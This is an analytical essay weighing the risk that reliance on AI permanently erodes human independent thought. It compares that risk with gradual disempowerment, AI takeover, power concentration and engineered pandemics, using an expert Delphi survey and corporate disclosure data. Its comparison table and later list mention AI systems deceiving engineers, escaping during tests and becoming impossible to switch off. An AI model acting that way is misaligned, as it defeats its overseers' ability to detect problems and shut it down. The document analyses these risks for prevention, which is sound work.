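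Bans on AI would also be harder to maintain than bans on social media. A teenager who leaves TikTok loses some entertainment and gossip, but a firm or an army that gave up AI advice would fall behind rivals that kept using it. Australia's age limit for social media was not aimed at chatbots, and children's use of them did not change significantly in its first three months, according to Engadget's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*. However, only a few companies build the most capable models, so a government that wanted chatbots to make users attempt a problem before helping them would have few firms to regulate. Users could get round such a rule by running a freely available model on their own computers, and judging by Australia's teenagers, many would do so if it were easy.

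## How this risk compares with other routes to catastrophe

Engineered pandemics, AI systems that seize control, and small groups that use AI to take power permanently could also cause a catastrophe. Losing independent thought would happen more slowly than most of these and might not kill anyone. It most resembles gradual disempowerment and is easy to confuse with it.

### How institutions could stop needing people

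*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their civilisation even if no AI system rebelled or suddenly became much more capable. The argument starts from two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and the systems can't run without people. The second reason is easier to overlook because it has always been true.

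In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and labour has received roughly 60% of GDP for over a century. People can buy coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want wages, and because customers earn wages too. If AI systems did most work better and more cheaply, most income would no longer go to workers, so they would have less to spend and firms would have less reason to make what workers want. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people to move into more complicated work. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could compete with people at nearly all mental work, which would leave workers nowhere to move to.

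This could happen without any company wanting it. A firm that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to one that didn't. AI systems can also work all night and are subject to few of the taxes and safety rules that apply to employees.

People might even stop learning skills before AI can replace them, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. Suppose a course costs £60,000 and raises a graduate's earnings by £8,000 a year. Over a 30-year career, she earns an extra £240,000. If she expects AI to take over the job after six years, she can expect only £48,000, which is less than the course costs. When enough people skip training for this reason, employers who still want human workers cannot find them and buy AI instead.

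States need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. For example, a general strike that stopped all taxes on wages for a month would cost a government 5% of its annual revenue if those taxes provided 60% of it, but only 0.5% if they provided 6%. In the second case, the government could outlast the strikers.

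Culture also depends on people, though less obviously. Until recently, a story or custom could spread only if people repeated it, and one that badly harmed those who adopted it was unlikely to last. Kulveit and colleagues expect machines to compete with people at art and companionship as well as at work. If AI systems made most of what people watched and supplied much of their conversation, ideas could spread because they suited the systems' owners, whether or not they benefited anyone else.

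People might try to use one of these systems to protect their place in another, for example by voting to tax AI companies or by making it shameful to replace staff. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these defences would weaken together. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on lobbying and changing public opinion, which brings friendlier laws and more profit. A government with powerful AI can influence what its citizens believe, which makes it harder for them to organise. Even the worst past regimes relied on human beings and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs, but AI could remove that limit.

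In the milder version of this future, people live comfortably on dividends or state payments while nearly all economic activity serves purposes they did not choose. In the harsher version, people can no longer afford to live because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in extinction, and say nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping it.

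The argument is more persuasive about the incentives to replace people than about whether their loss of power would be permanent. People would start with the votes, the armies and nearly all the property, and while they still had them, they could tax AI profits or give every citizen shares. If AI systems did what their users asked, people could also ask them to help notice and fix the problem. Kulveit and colleagues reply that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions is not enough, because every firm could have an obedient system and still have to replace its staff to survive.

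That is true of a single firm, but governments have often imposed industry-wide rules that no firm wanted to adopt alone, such as limits on working hours. But countries also compete, and there is no world government to impose rules on them. The loss would be hardest to reverse if governments put off acting until they no longer needed their citizens' support.

### Losing influence and losing judgement

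Gradual disempowerment does not require people to become worse at thinking. Citizens could read widely, argue well and understand exactly what is happening, while a government funded by AI profits ignores them because it no longer needs their taxes. People could also lose the ability to think independently while keeping their formal power. They might still have free elections and own the AI companies, but ask a chatbot how to vote and be unable to judge its answer.

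These two countries need different remedies. Holding school exams without AI would not restore people's influence in the first country, and giving people shares in AI companies would not restore their judgement in the second. Each loss can also cause the other. Voters who think poorly may not notice that they are losing influence until it is too late to object, and people who cannot affect public decisions have less reason to learn about them.

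Recovery should be easier if people lose only their power or only their independent thought. People who can think but have no power may at least see what has happened and look for a way back. People who have power but seldom think for themselves could still use it if a scandal or a stubborn minority prompted them to think for themselves again. A population that had lost both would have neither the wish to recover nor the means, so the case for calling the loss an existential catastrophe is strongest there.

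### What 272 experts expected by 2030

The survey in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* is the most detailed attempt to compare AI risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts rated the risks they said they knew about from a list of 24. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years.

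The experts thought dangerous capabilities had the highest chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments carried on as they were, at 21.5% on average. This category covers AI systems that could cause mass harm through means such as cyberattacks, weapons design or persuasion. The average was 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks and 18.0% for power centralisation. If companies and governments made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, these figures fell to 12%, 12% and 11%, but every risk on the list stayed above 5%.

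Loss of human agency was one of the 24 risks. Its estimated chance of catastrophe with new efforts was between 5% and 10%, since it was not among the five risks that stayed above 10%. One expert put the chance at 10% without new efforts and 5% with them, citing gradual disempowerment and the lock-in of values.

Overreliance and unsafe use, a separate category, ranked 8th when all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, but 20th for severity. The researchers suggest two possible reasons. Overreliance may look worse to people who know less about it, since any of the experts could name it as a concern but only those who claimed expertise in it rated its severity. Or the experts may be worried about something the severity scale does not measure.

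The percentages are probably too high. It is hard to take literally that even toxic content has more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, despite sensible precautions. The researchers acknowledge that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. A few alarmed people can also raise an average a lot. If nine experts put a risk at 1% and a tenth puts it at 60%, the average is 6.9%. Asking people to divide points among five boxes may also tempt them to put a few in each. One expert who rated overreliance wondered how much bias influenced changes of a round number like 5 or 10 points.

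### Why the survey does not test permanence

The survey's definition of catastrophe includes many disasters from which humanity would recover. The full scale, published by MIT FutureTech, covers ten kinds of harm, and experts had to base their ratings on whichever was worst. A million deaths, $100 billion in financial losses and "authoritarian lock-in" each counted as catastrophic. Covid-19, which has killed over seven million people by official counts, would therefore qualify. A loss of $100 billion is less than a thousandth of annual world output. The researchers note that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

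The scale's ten kinds of harm also don't include loss of skill or judgement, which is what critics of AI fear most here, so experts had to look for other kinds of damage. One mentioned lawyers who had used a chatbot's invented material in court, which could easily cost $10,000 in a single case. Another mentioned suicides linked to relying on AI for emotional support. These harms are real, but they differ from a woman's fear that her grandchildren will be unable to reason for themselves. The researchers add that experts may find it easier to picture a security disaster than a gradual social change, which could have affected the severity ratings.

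The survey covered five years because that was short enough for experts to judge from current trends and long enough for AI to change a lot. A child who started school when the survey began will be about ten when the period ends. An expert who was certain that children's reasoning would decline for forty years and never recover could still correctly give loss of human agency no points for catastrophe by 2030. The low severity ranking for overreliance is therefore weak evidence against a permanent loss, and the 5–10% figure for loss of human agency is not evidence for one.

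One expert thought that society might come to depend so heavily on millions of AI agents that it could not switch them off to find out what had gone wrong. On that view, the worst effects would come after 2030, but the best chances to prevent them might all come before then. Such a risk would score low in a survey of harm within five years, even if it was the most urgent one to work on.

### Speed, warning signs and neglect

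A risk may deserve more attention if few people are already working on it. One rough measure of this is how many companies mention the risk. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) searched the public documents of the world's 100 largest listed companies for any acknowledgement of the same 24 risks. The table combines these results with the Delphi figures for the scenario with pragmatic efforts. The other columns are rough judgements.

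| Route | Catastrophe by 2030 | Worst outcome | Speed | Early warnings | What could make it permanent | Companies that mention it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | 12% | Extinction | Weeks to years | Suspicious laboratory orders, first cases | Too few survivors to rebuild | 35% |
| AI takeover | 9% | Extinction | Days to years | Deception or escapes during tests | Systems nobody can switch off | 2% |
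| Concentration of power | 11% | Lasting tyranny | Months to decades | Cancelled elections, weakened courts | AI in place of soldiers and police | 0% |
| Gradual disempowerment | 5–10% | Extinction | Decades | Workers' falling share of income | Institutions that no longer need people | 4% |
| Loss of independent thought | 5–10% | A comfortable but stunted future | Decades or generations | Falling scores on tests without AI | Nobody able or willing to teach it | 4% |

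The percentages fit some of these routes badly. The pandemic row uses the figures for weapons and cyberattacks, and many of the companies counted in those figures were probably thinking of hackers. The last two rows have the same figures because the survey put both routes in one category.

Slow routes to catastrophe give people time to respond. A government that sees reasoning scores falling can try a remedy in a hundred schools, wait five years and then try another, whereas in a pandemic it may have only weeks. But a slow decline never forces anybody to act on a particular day, and each generation may take its own abilities as normal. A comfortable population could also argue for decades about whether it had a problem, whereas people agree that mass death is bad.

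Extinction is also permanent by definition, so the main uncertainty about an engineered pandemic is whether it would kill enough people. A loss of independent thought might be temporary, even if it were nearly universal. Such a loss therefore looks like a less severe and less certain risk than extinction, and the case for giving it priority is largely that it is neglected.

Saeri and colleagues give some support to that case. Of the 100 companies in their sample, 41 mentioned discrimination but only four mentioned loss of human agency, all in the information sector, which includes software and telecoms. Even in sectors that the Delphi experts rated as extremely vulnerable to loss of agency, only 10% of the largest companies mentioned it. However, the sample left out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not publicly listed, and companies tend to report risks to their own finances rather than risks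 to the public.

The harm itself has received attention. Researchers have run large trials on phones and chatbots, and Australia has passed laws about social media. But very few people study whether a loss of judgement could become permanent, and the expected damage depends heavily on the answer.

### International reports and company thresholds

In its section on human autonomy, the International AI Safety Report 2026, written by over 100 experts, cites early evidence that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and lead people to trust AI without enough scrutiny. It also notes that a small share of the tens of millions of people who use AI companions show signs of growing loneliness. These concerns are about present harm, and the report does not estimate the chance that any of it will become permanent. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly set up in 2025,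 is also meant to assess existing research, but there is hardly any research on whether such harm could become permanent.

Some AI companies have set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, at which they promise extra safeguards, but they differ on whether to include persuasion. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, covering models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked persuasion as one of four dangerous capabilities, but in April 2025 the company removed it and said it would deal with the problem through its usage rules and by investigating misuse. In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged the risks of highly persuasive models, but said it did not yet understand the capability well enough to make commitments about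 it. All three companies have signed a European code of practice that requires them to assess harmful manipulation.

One difficulty is deciding where to set a threshold. A developer can test whether a model helps a novice make a weapon, and few people would want it to. But a chatbot that shifts opinions by ten points in a short conversation might be spreading propaganda or correcting a conspiracy theory, and the developer can't tell which from the size of the shift.

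Like the European ban on manipulation, a threshold for manipulation would miss people who willingly hand over their thinking. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* similarly suggests that guardrails on models may not be enough to deal with trends such as the replacement of human labour, so governments may also need competition policy and labour protections. For independent thought, the equivalent is probably for schools and employers to require people to do some tasks unaided.

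### How much depends on permanence

With the same invented numbers as before, the chance of a widespread decline is 24% (80% × 30%), and a permanent one would destroy half of the future's value. The expected loss is therefore 12% of the future's value (24% × 50%) multiplied by the chance that a widespread decline is permanent.

| Chance that a widespread decline is permanent | Expected share of future value lost | Roughly |
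|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.012% | 1 part in 8,300 |
| 1% | 0.12% | 1 part in 830 |
| 10% | 1.2% | 1 part in 83 |

The other two numbers can't rise nearly as much. If widespread decline were certain, the result would be only about four times as large, and if that decline destroyed all of the future's value, the result would only double. But both numbers could be much lower. Someone who thinks a pleasant but unthinking future would be 95% as good as the best one would divide every result by ten.

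These figures cover about the same range as estimates for engineered pandemics. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the typical specialist gave a 1% chance that an engineered pathogen would cause human extinction by 2100. The typical superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of prediction, gave 0.01%. In 2020, Ord put the chance that an engineered pandemic would cause an existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in thirty, and the chance for AI that does not share human values at one in ten. Whether the loss of independent thought ranks above or below pandemics therefore depends on which estimates one chooses. The pandemic estimates have the advantage of drawing on some knowledge of how diseases spread and kill.

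The chance that a widespread decline is permanent also depends on whether people still control their institutions. Suppose they do in 90% of declines, and 0.1% of those declines are permanent. In the other 10%, AI systems or a small group run the institutions, and half of those declines are permanent. The overall chance of permanence is 0.09% plus 5%, or about 5.1%, and 98% of it comes from cases where people have lost control.

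If that is roughly right, most of the direct risk overlaps with AI takeover, concentration of power and gradual disempowerment. Preventing those would also prevent most permanent losses of independent thought. Adding this risk to the others would therefore count many of the same futures twice. Protecting people's judgement might still be a good way to prevent all of these outcomes.

### Poor judgement as a cause of other catastrophes

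Some writers would treat a loss of independent thought mainly as a risk factor, something that makes other catastrophes more likely without being one itself. Ord's best-known example is a war between great powers, which might not end civilisation but could lead countries to build weapons that would.

This indirect danger does not depend on the decline in judgement being permanent. Suppose the other existential risks add up to 10% this century, and a widespread decline would raise that to 11%. With a 24% chance of such a decline, the expected increase is 0.24 percentage points. If those catastrophes would destroy nearly all of the future's value, the resulting expected loss is twice the direct loss in the middle row of the table. On these numbers, the indirect danger is larger than the direct one whenever the chance of permanence is below 2%.

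A decline in judgement could plausibly make each of the other routes more likely:

- Officials who cannot assess a laboratory's safety case may approve dangerous work on viruses.
- Engineers who have stopped checking what AI systems produce may miss signs that one is deceiving them.
- Soldiers and civil servants who are used to following a machine's advice may be less likely to refuse an unlawful order.
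- Voters may fail to protect their influence while they still have it.

But nobody has measured any of these effects, and the increase of a tenth is a guess. Almost anything bad for society, including poverty and corruption, could also count as a risk factor. To justify giving poor judgement special attention, someone would have to show that it raises the other risks more than those problems do, or is cheaper to prevent.

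The erosion of independent thought could also reduce the risk of catastrophe. A 2022 study of 177 countries by the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators found that infection rates were lower where people trusted the government and one another more. People who followed official advice may have been safer than those who insisted on working everything out for themselves. Following advice helps only when the advice is good, but in an emergency most people have no time to check it. AI could also improve collective judgement by catching officials' mistakes or talking people out of conspiracy theories. Overall risk might then fall even if individuals became worse at reasoning alone.

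The danger may depend largely on whose judgement gets worse. A few thousand people decide how to handle the most dangerous viruses and when to release the most capable AI models. If they still think well, the world might avoid catastrophe from pandemics and AI takeover for a century, even if most people reason rather badly. Getting those few thousand to practise without AI and check one another's work would be much easier than changing how billions of people use their phones. But it would not help much against gradual disempowerment or a seizure of power, which are harder to resist if only a small minority can see what is happening.
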